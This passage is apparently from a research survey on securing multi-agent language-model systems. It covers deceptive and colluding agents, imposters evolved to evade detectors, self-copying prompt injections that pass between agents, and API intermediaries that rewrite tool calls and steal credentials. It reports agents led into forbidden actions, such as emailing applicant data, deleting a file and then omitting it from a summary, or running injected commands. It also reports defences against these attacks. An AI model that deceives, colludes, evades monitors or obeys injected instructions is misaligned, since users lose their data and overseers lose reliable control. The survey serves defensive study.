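Yang and colleagues found average losses of no more than about 7% when models exchanged text, while in the Mixture-of-Agents experiments one opposer lowered scores on the passage questions by 7 to about 50 points. (A promoter, which did not attack the right answer, lowered them by as little as 1 point.) The largest difference between the experiments is probably what the honest models could check. Every participant in a debate about a mathematics problem has the whole problem and can solve it again, whereas the Mixture-of-Agents aggregator had to choose between conflicting accounts of a story it had not been given.

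Two transcripts from AlpacaEval illustrate how the aggregator's response depended on whether it could check the deceiver's claim. In one, a user has 12 eggs, drops 2, eats 5 and asks how many are left. The deceiver invented a mathematician and a study to argue for 5.8. The aggregator could do the subtraction itself, so it answered 5 and dismissed the study as not directly relevant. In the other, a user asks which soil suits a cactus. Five honest answers recommended soil that drains well, while the deceiver cited invented research in favour of clay and silt. Because the aggregator could not look up the research, it presented the matter as an ongoing debate and compromised by suggesting a mixture with some clay.

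The deceivers also had different instructions. An opposer had to defend one wrong answer and attack the right one, so it produced a focused argument. The steered model in the other study scored close to zero on most datasets when used alone, and other models may find answers that bad easy to ignore. In debate it lowered the average score by only about 3%, but in a routed system the chosen model's answer goes straight to the user.

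The corrupted model's share also differed. One corrupted model in the last layer wrote a third of what the Mixture-of-Agents aggregator read, whereas the one in *Among Us* was one of six participants. Giving the aggregator the passage and changing nothing else would show how much checking matters, but Wolf and colleagues report no such test.

The bank's system resembles the passage questions more than the mathematics problems. Its aggregator reads two recommendations but not the baker's statements, so if a corrupted assessor invented a missed payment, the aggregator could not check it. The bank could give the aggregator the file, or at least require each assessor to quote the entry it relies on and have ordinary software check that the entry exists.

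### Running the aggregator on every subset

Wolf and colleagues based their first defence on how Venice chose its doge, alternating votes with random draws so that no family could control the outcome. Given three answers, the system runs the aggregator on each of the seven non-empty subsets (three single answers, three pairs and the full set) and takes the most common result. This takes seven calls instead of one.

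If one answer is corrupted, three of the seven subsets leave it out. Suppose the aggregator is right on all three of those and wrong on the subset that contains only the corrupted answer. It then needs one more correct result for a majority, from the two mixed pairs or the full set. If each of these goes wrong independently with probability $p$, the vote succeeds with probability

$$P = 1 - p^3$$

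At $p = 0.56$, the worst-case error rate without a defence, the formula gives an accuracy of 82%, but the measured accuracy was 61%. The same misleading argument appears in all three mixed subsets, so their failures are far from independent, and in a pair it makes up half of what the aggregator reads instead of a third. When the passage is split, honest answers can also be wrong when they appear alone.

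### Discarding the minority

Another defence, which needs less computation, compares the answers before the aggregator reads them. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers have similar lists. A standard algorithm then sorts the answers into two groups. The system discards the smaller group and runs the aggregator once on the larger one.

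The table shows how the defences performed in the worst case, where the passage was split and Mixtral was the aggregator.

| Defence | Accuracy | Aggregator calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 1 |
| Tell the aggregator which answers group together | 55% | 1 |
| Vote over seven subsets | 61% | 7 |
| Run the seven subsets, then discard the minority of results | 80% | 8 |
| Discard the minority answer directly | 82% | 1 |

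Discarding the minority answer brought the system fairly close to the 89% it achieved when the researchers removed the opposer by hand, and restored the AlpacaEval win rate to 50.2%. Showing the aggregator how the answers were grouped, without discarding any, worked much less well.

The method assumes that the corrupted answers are the minority. If two of the three second-layer models were corrupted and gave the same wrong answer, the system would probably discard the only answer from an uncorrupted model. Sorting three different answers into two groups also always leaves one alone, so the filter discards an answer even when no model is corrupted. The paper's tables don't include a test of how much this harms performance in a system with no corrupted models.

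*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw evidence that the others did not. At the bank, this could be the one assessor that read the accountant's letter about parental leave. Discarding the minority would remove the only recommendation based on the full facts and leave the decision to models that share the same errors.

### Outside judges

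Yang and colleagues tested judges from outside the system. Before the models collaborate, the judge scores each model's initial answer and disables the lowest scorers. One judge was an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and the other was a reward model, which is trained to give higher scores to answers people would prefer. For comparison, they also tried defences without a judge, such as having the models vote on which members looked suspicious.

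The paper reports that systems defended by outside judges achieved, on average, 96.8% of their original scores, counting anything above the original as 100%. Without any defence, the same calculation gives about 84%, so the judges restored roughly four fifths of the lost performance. The defences without a judge restored a little under three fifths. One of them, which chose at random between a router's top two models, lowered the programming score from 0.836 under attack to 0.721.

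Safety was the hardest area to defend. CocoNot tests whether a model declines requests it should not fulfil. The steered model cut the graph router's CocoNot score from 0.613 to 0.168, and the judges raised it only to 0.48–0.49. In the feedback system with the reinforcement-trained model, the score was slightly lower with either judge than with no defence. A judge that prefers helpful answers might mark down a correct refusal, though the paper does not test this explanation.

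The test was also easy for the reward model. Yang and colleagues had used reinforcement learning to train their deceiver to get low scores from what appears to be the same reward model, so its answers were the kind that this model would reject. A real attacker would instead aim for answers that are wrong but score well. Routing also no longer saves money if the reward model has to score an answer from every model for every request.

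A system can also learn which of its members should communicate, instead of judging them. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) tested this with three copies of an open OpenAI model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Replacing one copy with a model that answered wrongly lowered the score by 2.86 points, compared with 8.57 for an ordinary debate and 10.00 for two other systems. All three figures fit a test of 70 questions, on which they would equal two, six and seven extra mistakes. The advantage is plausible, but the sample is probably too small to show how large the advantage is.

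### Corrupted models that work together

In the harder tests, several corrupted members cooperate with each other or adapt to the defence. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) used groups of ten agents built on recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4, and gave the attacker control of two. The attacker tested its attack on a copy of the system and revised the two agents' answers together. The tasks covered education, finance, healthcare, law and news.

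When the attacker knew the whole system, attacks succeeded in up to 100% of tasks against aggregators that summarised all the answers or picked the one with the highest score for confidence or quality. Even an attacker who knew neither the honest answers nor the aggregator's method or model made a summarising aggregator give a wrong answer in 61% of the news tasks.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the answer that most resembles the others. For a group of $m$ answers, of which at most $f$ are corrupted, the system adds up each answer's similarity to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and picks the answer with the highest total. With ten answers and two corrupted, each answer has six neighbours. An uncorrupted answer's neighbours can all come from the other seven uncorrupted ones, but at least five of a corrupted answer's neighbours must be uncorrupted answers that differ from it. The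 rule kept attack success near zero, even when the attackers knew the rule and tailored their answers to it.

The rule needs a fairly large group. With three answers and one suspected member, the number of neighbours is zero, so the rule could not have protected the three-model layer in the Mixture-of-Agents experiments. It also picks a single answer, so it loses any benefit of merging several.

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for the rule, but it is much weaker than the experimental results. The proof assumes that honest answers cluster around the correct one. For ten answers and two attackers, it shows that the chosen answer's similarity to the correct one exceeds $1 - 10.2\,\epsilon$ with probability above $1 - 10\,e^{-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures how widely honest answers scatter. If half of the honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.9, 95% confidence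 requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.28. The lower bound is then about −1.8, which guarantees nothing because similarity can never fall below −1. The guarantee becomes useful only when honest answers are almost identical in meaning. If most members share a mistake, as models from different companies often do, the rule will choose the mistake.

Cooperation also helps attackers in a discussion. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared corrupted members that acted separately with ones that read each other's messages and either backed an ally's argument or tried a new one. Across three models and three sets of questions, the share of correct final votes was 35.7% under separate attacks and 30.3% under cooperative ones. This is a relative drop of about 15%. The paper gives the relative drop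 as 5.34%, which is actually the difference in percentage points. Most of the difference came from GPT-5-Nano, while the results for Qwen-Plus and GPT-3.5 changed much less.

Some defences, including *BlindGuard* (2025), were less effective when the attackers cooperated. BlindGuard learns what normal behaviour looks like and flags departures from it. With GPT-5-Nano, it raised success on the three sets of questions by 14, 30 and 16 points against separate attackers, but by only 6, 21 and 8 points against cooperating ones. Its developers had found it better than an older detector, G-Safeguard, against colluding members. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, G-Safeguard did better in seven of nine comparisons, which suggests that the ranking depends on the form of collusion.

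In Luo and colleagues' own defence, a language model checks each sentence, marks the false ones and writes corrections. For each member, the system adds up the checker's confidence in the errors. Members whose total exceeds a threshold lose their vote, and the others read a corrected version of their messages. With GPT-5-Nano under cooperative attack, the defence raised success on general exam questions from 39% to 80%, and on logic puzzles from 6.5% to 41%. A checker that can correct such statements might also be able to answer the questions itself, so some of the gain may come from adding a capable model. The defence would help the bank less, because the checker can't tell from general knowledge whether the baker missed a payment in March.

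### Adaptive deceivers at chess

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) measures the damage from a deceiver that evolves to avoid detection. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move in a game of chess and voted on it, and a chess program scored the positions. The table gives the median final advantage, in pawns, over 20 games in each setting.

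| Setting | Advantage |
|---|---|
| One model alone | 0 |
| Four honest models | +1.98 |
| Three honest models and one weak but honest player | +0.91 |
| Four honest models, warned that one might be an imposter | +0.47 |
| One evolved imposter, no defence | −2.85 |
| One evolved imposter, members warned | +1.45 |
| One evolved imposter, outside detector that removes suspects | +2.62 |

A deceiver did far more harm than an incompetent member, so estimates of attack damage based on ordinary model errors may be too low. Warning the members helped when an imposter was present but weakened play by about a pawn and a half when there was none. Honest models accused each other, and some identified themselves as the imposter.

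The outside detector, a small model trained on earlier imposters, worked best when it silently removed a suspect instead of reporting its suspicions to the others. In that setting, it removed the imposter in 89% of games and expelled only one honest member across all 20. The comparison slightly favours it, because the same member was the imposter throughout each of those games, while in the other settings the role moved at random from turn to turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was prompted to judge the discussions but had no such training, missed 61% of the imposters. This casts some doubt on using a model without that training as an outside judge against a skilled deceiver.

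Even trained detectors become less effective as imposters adapt. A simple classifier based on pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 on early imposters but 0.02 on those that had evolved to avoid it, by a measure that combines missed imposters and false accusations. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) reports a smaller problem for a defence that scores how each message supports or contradicts others. The defence still identified 81% to 82% of corrupted members that knew how the scoring worked.

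Le Mercier and colleagues reduced the problem by designing their detector to adjust to a new strategy from 20 labelled examples, half of them from imposters. Labels were easy to get in the chess experiments because the researchers knew who the imposter was, but the bank would have to discover that an assessor was corrupted before it could label any examples.

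## Experiments with injected instructions that pass from model to model

An attacker can also mislead an aggregator without corrupting any model. A malicious instruction in a document can make an uncorrupted model send a false or dangerous message to other models, which may never receive the document itself.

### How an instruction gets past its first reader

Language models receive their instructions and their data as the same kind of text. In a chain, each model tends to treat the previous model's output as part of its own instructions or notes, even if some of it came from an untrusted source.

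Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents (language models that can use software tools), all running on GPT-5.2. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator gave them tasks. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Each agent had a defence that kept material from its own tools away from the component that planned its actions, so the database agent and the coordinator behaved normally. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's orders and also sent the email.

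At each handover, a model may repeat the instruction word for word, act on it and pass on only the effect, or drop it. The second case is the hardest to detect because the text passed on no longer contains a command. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for advice from a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file. Two agents deleted the file and returned the advice. The coordinating model's final answer summarised the page without mentioning the deletion, so a reader could not tell from the answer that the attack had succeeded.

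False statements can also become harder to catch further along a chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), GPT-4o detected 72.0% of planted errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, after other models had based calculations and explanations on them. The experiment did not test injections, but a false statement produced by an injection could become harder to detect in the same way.

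A summary can create an instruction even without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied agents that summarise their work for a fresh copy of the same model. In tests on new tasks, 1.3% of summaries by gpt-oss-20b and 0.1% by Qwen3-8B stated a permission that the records did not support, such as an approval that someone had withdrawn. Replacing the sentences that stated these permissions with neutral text cut the next model's unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48.

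### Surviving four stages

Suppose each model in a chain passes an instruction on with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it survives $n$ stages is

$$P = p^n$$

With four stages and $p = 0.8$, the instruction reaches the end about 41% of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). This rises to 66% at $p = 0.9$ and falls to 24% at $p = 0.7$.

Adding a request to copy an injected instruction can raise $p$, the chance that each model passes the instruction on. If the request raised $p$ from 30% to 80% in a chain of four summarisers, the instruction would survive all four stages in 41% of cases instead of fewer than 1%.

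When models share a message history, an injected instruction can reach a later model even if the models in between don't repeat it. Suppose that in a chain of four models, only the first reads the document, and it copies the instruction into the shared history with probability 0.8. If the last model reads the history and follows the instruction with probability 0.8, the attack succeeds 64% of the time, whatever the two middle models do. *AgentSys* (2026) describes the same problem within a single agent, where an instruction that enters the growing history stays in every later input.

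An instruction stored in a model's memory has more chances to be passed on. If the model passes it on in one task out of five, the chance that it does so at least once in ten tasks is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

Assuming independence may also make the chain look safer than it is. If half of all attack texts always get through and the rest get through each stage 60% of the time, the average at the first stage is still 80%, but about 56% survive all four because the weaker texts drop out early. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a weakness.

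These figures measure how often the instruction survives, not how often it causes harm. At the bank, an instruction in the accountant's letter could cause harm at the first stage by making the summariser describe the baker's income as stable, even if no later model received the instruction.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested instructions that each model is told to pass on. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo in chains where one model read an email, PDF or web page and others then planned, summarised, edited or wrote. Each model saw the full message history in one arrangement and only part of it in the other. The dataset paired 120 user requests with three kinds of attack: scams, manipulated content and links to malware. Lee and Tiwari also tested data theft, which required at least three models with different tools to work together.

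The comparison attack contained an order for the first model to pass to the second, but no instruction to copy the attack further. When the models shared a full history, the self-copying attack's success rate for purposes other than data theft was 13.92% higher with GPT-4o and 209% higher with GPT-3.5. In data theft involving more than three models, the simpler attack did better by an average of 8.48%, probably because copying added another task that could fail.

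When models received only partial histories, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often than with full histories, but the simpler attack rarely got past two models. This fits the survival calculation, since one model that fails to pass on the instruction can break the chain when the others do not receive the original.

Lee and Tiwari also conclude that stronger models are not inherently safer, because GPT-4o carried out the attacks more reliably once misled. They write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of self-copying attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. These figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they are probably percentages of failed attacks, not all attacks.

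### Growth in a larger group

Lee and Tiwari then simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one agent that carried the instruction. The number of carriers rose quickly and then levelled off. A simple equation gives this shape. If $i_t$ is the share of agents carrying the instruction and $\beta$ is the chance that a conversation passes it on, then

$$i_{t+1} = i_t + \beta\,i_t(1-i_t)$$

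The number of carriers can nearly double each turn at first, but growth slows once carriers mostly meet other carriers. The instruction reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns and all 50 in about 10.7. The paper interprets the smaller number of turns per agent as more efficient spread in large groups, but turns per agent would also fall in any process that starts by doubling. With $\beta = 1$, the equation gives about five turns for 10 agents and eight for 50.

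The rapid growth also depended on manipulating the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. GPT-4o rated the basic attack text 1.94 out of 10 on average, and it stopped spreading after three turns. When the attack also manipulated the scoring, the average rose to 10 and the instruction spread through the whole town.

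### What newer models do

Later experiments confirm that instructions can spread through many models, but the results vary greatly. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find messages that spread beliefs or actions between agents. In their main chain experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their chat history between meetings, so a message could persist only in files.

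Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the injected instructions completely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and Tiwari's warning about stronger models therefore still applies to some of them, but Sonnet 4.6's result shows that a capable model can resist.

Agents that saved the message in a file loaded automatically into their instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere, which often never mentioned it to the next agent. Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mainly because it distracted those carrying the message.

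*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested personal assistants that never talked to each other but read and wrote files their users exchanged. In the main experiment, the attack got assistants to send new files through the attacker's online service, which restored a clean copy of the injected instructions. A separate test did not use this service. The table shows how often the attack reached successive assistants and the estimated chance that it would continue after each step.

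| Model | First assistant | Second in chain | Fourth in chain | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 76% | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the service | 38% | 30% | 5% | 0.73 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it involves a different model and counts an assistant only if it kept both the attacker's goal and the instruction to spread it. The other rows require only the goal. The last column also adjusts for simulations that ended while the attack was still spreading.

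In larger simulations with 30 assistants, the number affected grew at a roughly constant rate of about one every two time steps, instead of almost doubling as in the simulated towns. An assistant had to read an affected file before it could adopt the goal, and most assistants that adopted it infected no others. But one file, which clearing an assistant's memory would not have removed, kept affecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its simulation.

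Finding an effective attack was much harder against some models. The search took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, the attack was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs. The researchers did not test the strongest assistants available.

Commercial coding agents are also vulnerable to multi-step attacks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) tested 837 combinations of task, goal and injection point against Claude Code and 1,016 against Codex. At least one attempt succeeded for 505 of the Claude Code combinations (60%) and 765 of the Codex combinations (75%). The instructions travelled through files, memory and work delegated to other agents. Because each combination could be attempted several times, these percentages overstate the chance that a single attempt succeeds. They also do not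 separate out attacks that passed between models.

A model's good score on a standard test may be a poor guide to how well it resists a persistent attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated common robustness tests, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable to an automated attacker trained for the purpose.

### When rewriting removes the instruction

Exact copying can preserve an instruction through a long chain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes updated results for Morris-II, an attack on email assistants that store messages and retrieve them when writing new ones. After 20 steps, the attack still worked nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the loss was spread evenly, about 98% of the attacks on Gemini survived each step. At 80% per step,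 only about 1% would have lasted through all 20.

Rewriting tends to change the message, as it did in the relay experiments without an attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents retelling a belief in their own words often made it milder or lost its point. In one chain, a message about American dominance became a harmless note about computer infrastructure. Some messages kept spreading after losing their original content, so continued copying doesn't prove that the attacker's goal survived.

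In the file-sharing test without an outside service, assistants hindered the attack's spread more by leaving it out of files than by rewording it. Assistants that already had the attack in memory left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first step and about 65% at the next two. Among files that still carried it, 72% to 80% contained a word-for-word copy of the instruction to spread. The later figures are uncertain because only 14 affected files remained at the second step and five at the third.

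An ordinary summary can partly filter out injected instructions, but attackers can adapt to it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that summarising and paraphrasing can remove a message's request to be copied, and describes an automated search for messages that survive these changes.

Mixing a message with other material can also stop it from spreading. When Papadopoulos and colleagues made agents communicate through a local imitation of a social network, their usual search found no message that kept spreading. Agents were more suspicious of posts, and unrelated posts diluted the message. A bank's aggregator also mixes several texts, but it may offer less protection because it reads only a few and is instructed to use them.

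Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a merging stage more directly in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, in which an orchestrator assigned tasks and combined the results. Attacks designed to corrupt the combined result through one agent's output succeeded in 28% of attempts. Merging might have stopped some of the other attempts, but it is unclear how many without a comparison system that passed the output on unmerged.

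### Labels and signatures

In Lee and Tiwari's tests, labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attack success rate by only 5% when used on its own. The next model can see from the label where the text came from, but not whether to obey it.

Labels worked much better when combined with other defences. Special symbols that separated agents' text from users' text initially stopped every attack, but 76% of attacks succeeded once the researchers adapted them. Labels and symbols together stopped all of them. Labels with an instruction never to change the user's request let 3% through, and labels with the user's request repeated around each agent's answer let 16% through. Lee and Tiwari wrote the attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones might get past labels.

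Paul and Nandy tested stronger measures on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, with 50 texts for each of 14 attack methods. For each method, they used the highest success rate among the three models.

| Defence | Instructions in outside material | Instructions in agents' messages | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
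| Filter at each agent's boundary | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of unusual communication | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The signature result probably overstates how much protection signatures give. A cryptographic signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is safe. If the bank's summariser copied a hostile line from the accountant's letter, it would sign that summary like any other. The record of origin could show the next stage that the summary contains outside material, but someone would still have to decide what to do with it.

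The boundary filter reportedly checked every message between agents, so it is puzzling that attacks in those messages succeeded as often as before. The paper reports that all four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but weighting its category results by the number of attack methods gives 3.2%. The attack texts stayed fixed during the evaluation, so an attacker who adapted to the defences might succeed more often.

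### Separating data from instructions

A different approach is to keep outside text from the model that plans actions. CaMeL, the defence each agent had in the GPT-5.2 experiment, does this with two models. One receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out which tools to use and when. The other reads the outside material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, so an instruction in a document can affect a value or which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new action.

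*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) reports that a single agent protected by CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, while an undefended system solved 84%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues extended the method to several agents by sending trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner sees the instructions but not the data. In their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Most of the benefit on these tasks came from protecting agents individually, but the separate channels close the gap that the job-applicant attack exploited. An operator handling sensitive data might consider that worth the extra loss in performance, which was modest for the strongest models.

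Separation protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of answers, because the model that reads the outside material can still write a false summary. At the bank, such a summary could mislead both assessors without adding a tool call.

### Warnings and limits on actions

In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, a short warning about self-spreading messages protected agents almost completely, even when the researchers searched for new messages to defeat it. Some warned agents also persuaded agents carrying the message to remove it. But the warning described the exact threat, so it might not help against a hidden sentence about the baker's income that includes no instruction to repeat it.

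Other defences are designed on the assumption that an attack will sometimes mislead a model. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds but needs limits because some customers will lie. In Paul and Nandy's tests, limiting each agent to the tools for its role prevented every observed attempt to use tools outside that role. It reduced the success rate of instructions in outside material only from 43% to 34%, because a misled agent could still misuse its permitted tools or pass on false text.

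Limits can also apply after a model has read outside material. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends allowing connections only to approved addresses, or asking the user before sending a file to a new address. Either measure would block the service that restored the attack, but neither would stop the assistants from copying the attack themselves. The researchers also tested a classifier that checks new memories for instructions that did not come from the user. It flagged every affected memory from their main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

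The bank could deny its summariser access to email and the internet, since the job requires neither. To catch a false summary, it could have ordinary software recalculate the baker's monthly income from the statements and send the file to a loan officer if the result contradicts the summary.

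## Observations of deployed routing services and pipelines

Most of the attacks described above took place in systems that researchers had built. The evidence from commercial services is mainly about intermediaries, because researchers can open an account, send ordinary requests and compare the results with those from the model provider's own service. Studies usually call intermediaries "routers" or "relays", although many of these services only forward each request to the model that the customer names.

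### What an intermediary can read and change

Adding an intermediary to an application can be as simple as changing one web address in its settings. Crosley (2026) explains in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that people do this to reach many models through one account, save money, or use models that are hard to buy in their region.

The intermediary can read encrypted requests and answers because the application addresses its requests to the intermediary. It decrypts each request and sends it to the model provider over a second encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the traffic on either connection, but the intermediary holds both the request and the answer as unencrypted text. The application has no copy of the provider's original answer to compare with the one it receives.

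An intermediary can rewrite text, substitute a cheaper model or misreport how many tokens a request used, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It can also store the conversation, which leaves no trace in the answer.

Using assessors from two companies would not protect the baker's bank if it reached both through the same dishonest intermediary, which could change both recommendations. Defences that discard the minority answer would fail for the same reason.

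Intermediaries also buy access from each other. Crosley describes a developer who buys from a reseller, which uses an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which contacts the company running the model. All of them can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

### Altered commands and stolen credentials

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid intermediaries, bought from Shopify storefronts and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each service in an isolated environment. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are structured instructions in a model's answer that tell software to, for example, run a command or install a package.

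The environment carried out every tool call and recorded network connections and changes to files. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a service as injecting code only if it replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled. They also let decoy credentials pass through the services and watched for anyone using the credentials.

| Behaviour | Paid services (28) | Free services (400) |
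|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected code only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a decoy credential for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two services in the second row are also counted in the first. One behaved honestly for the first 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project without asking for approval. A short test would have missed both, so the count of nine is a minimum for this sample. The credential counts are also minimums, because a service that copied a credential without using it would have looked honest.

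The counts don't give a rate for intermediaries in general. Most of the services came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones, and the study left out business and invitation-only services. The paid sample is also small. One in 28 is 3.6%, but even if the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%. The study therefore can't show whether paying makes a customer safer.

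Liu and colleagues also tested intermediaries that are insecure rather than dishonest. They set up poorly protected decoy services on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses, and other services began passing traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, Codex ran commands without asking the user first, so a hostile operator could have run commands on those users' computers. These figures measure exposure, not harm, and people who use cheap resellers may be less cautious than other developers.

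### Answers, permissions and bills

Wu and colleagues studied a different part of the market, choosing 20 services that had English-language websites, accepted credit cards or PayPal, and offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They found candidates through chatbots' recommendations, community lists and web searches, so the sample was not random. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more.

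For each model, the researchers picked 25 questions that the official version answered reliably and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through the intermediary and through the official service, and flagged services with statistically significant differences in accuracy. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the others (p = 0.07), which suggests a link with price but doesn't establish one. The flagged differences varied greatly in size. At one cheap service, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% correctly, compared with 100% through the official service. At another, GPT-6 Astra scored 94%, compared with 99% through the official service.

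A flag does not prove that the service used another model, because hidden instructions, different settings or more frequent refusals could also lower accuracy. In an early pilot, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

Passing the test also does not prove that the model was genuine. In simulations that mixed recorded answers, the test flagged the substitution only 4% of the time when a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers were replaced with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and 78% of the time when half were replaced. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) instead tried to identify the model from its characteristic responses, and reports widespread substitution among the services it audited. One service's "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

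When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the researchers did not retest the official service against itself. But one service that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round and fell 25 percentage points short of it in the second. It sometimes answered that Super Bowl LX had not happened yet and sometimes answered the same question correctly, so part of its traffic may have been reaching an older model.

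The researchers also included a tool in some requests and told the model not to use it. Four services returned 30 calls to it, 24 of them from one service. The official services returned none, and neither did any intermediary in the second round. The calls were harmless and their cause is unclear, but an application should check each call against its own rules before carrying it out.

Billing problems were harder to see. Five services reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The official service counted one question as 36 tokens, while two of the intermediaries counted it as 4,416. The extra tokens could come from hidden instructions or from false counting. All five services had accuracy flags in both rounds. Hidden instructions that lengthen the input and change the answers would fit this pattern, but the study can't confirm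 that they were the cause.

Only six services let the researchers check their account balance automatically before and after the tests. All six charged exactly their listed prices for the tokens they reported, including one that reported thousands of extra tokens. A customer who compared only the price per token would have found nothing wrong.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to coding and set-up questions. This is consistent with the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, who found that 2.1% of the services in their sample injected code. At that rate, the chance of finding none among 20 services is about 65%. The test might also have missed conditional attacks, because it used single questions without real credentials or running tools.

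### What coding agents do with an altered answer

Fu, Li and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether coding agents carry out altered tool calls (*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). They built their own intermediary and wrote 400 malicious actions, such as running an unknown program, stealing credentials or adding faulty code. They inserted each action into each of three programming tasks, one action per run, for a total of 1,200 runs per set-up. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the actions.

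It is unsurprising that agents with approval turned off ran commands added by the intermediary, because little in that mode is meant to stop a command. The more informative result is that stricter modes also failed to stop them. Claude Code's planning mode should only read files, but it enforces this limit through the prompt, so an action that the intermediary added after the model had answered still ran. Automatic reviews didn't stop the actions either, and the review requests passed through the same intermediary. The tests left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks a person for approval, so they do not show that human approval fails.

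The agents usually still completed the original task. In tests with Claude Code and four models, the success rate fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether the agent had fixed the bug might not notice the attack.

Two safeguards helped somewhat. An allowlist, which permits only approved web addresses and packages, stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious actions. A separate model that reviewed actions over a direct connection stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the model and the form of attack.

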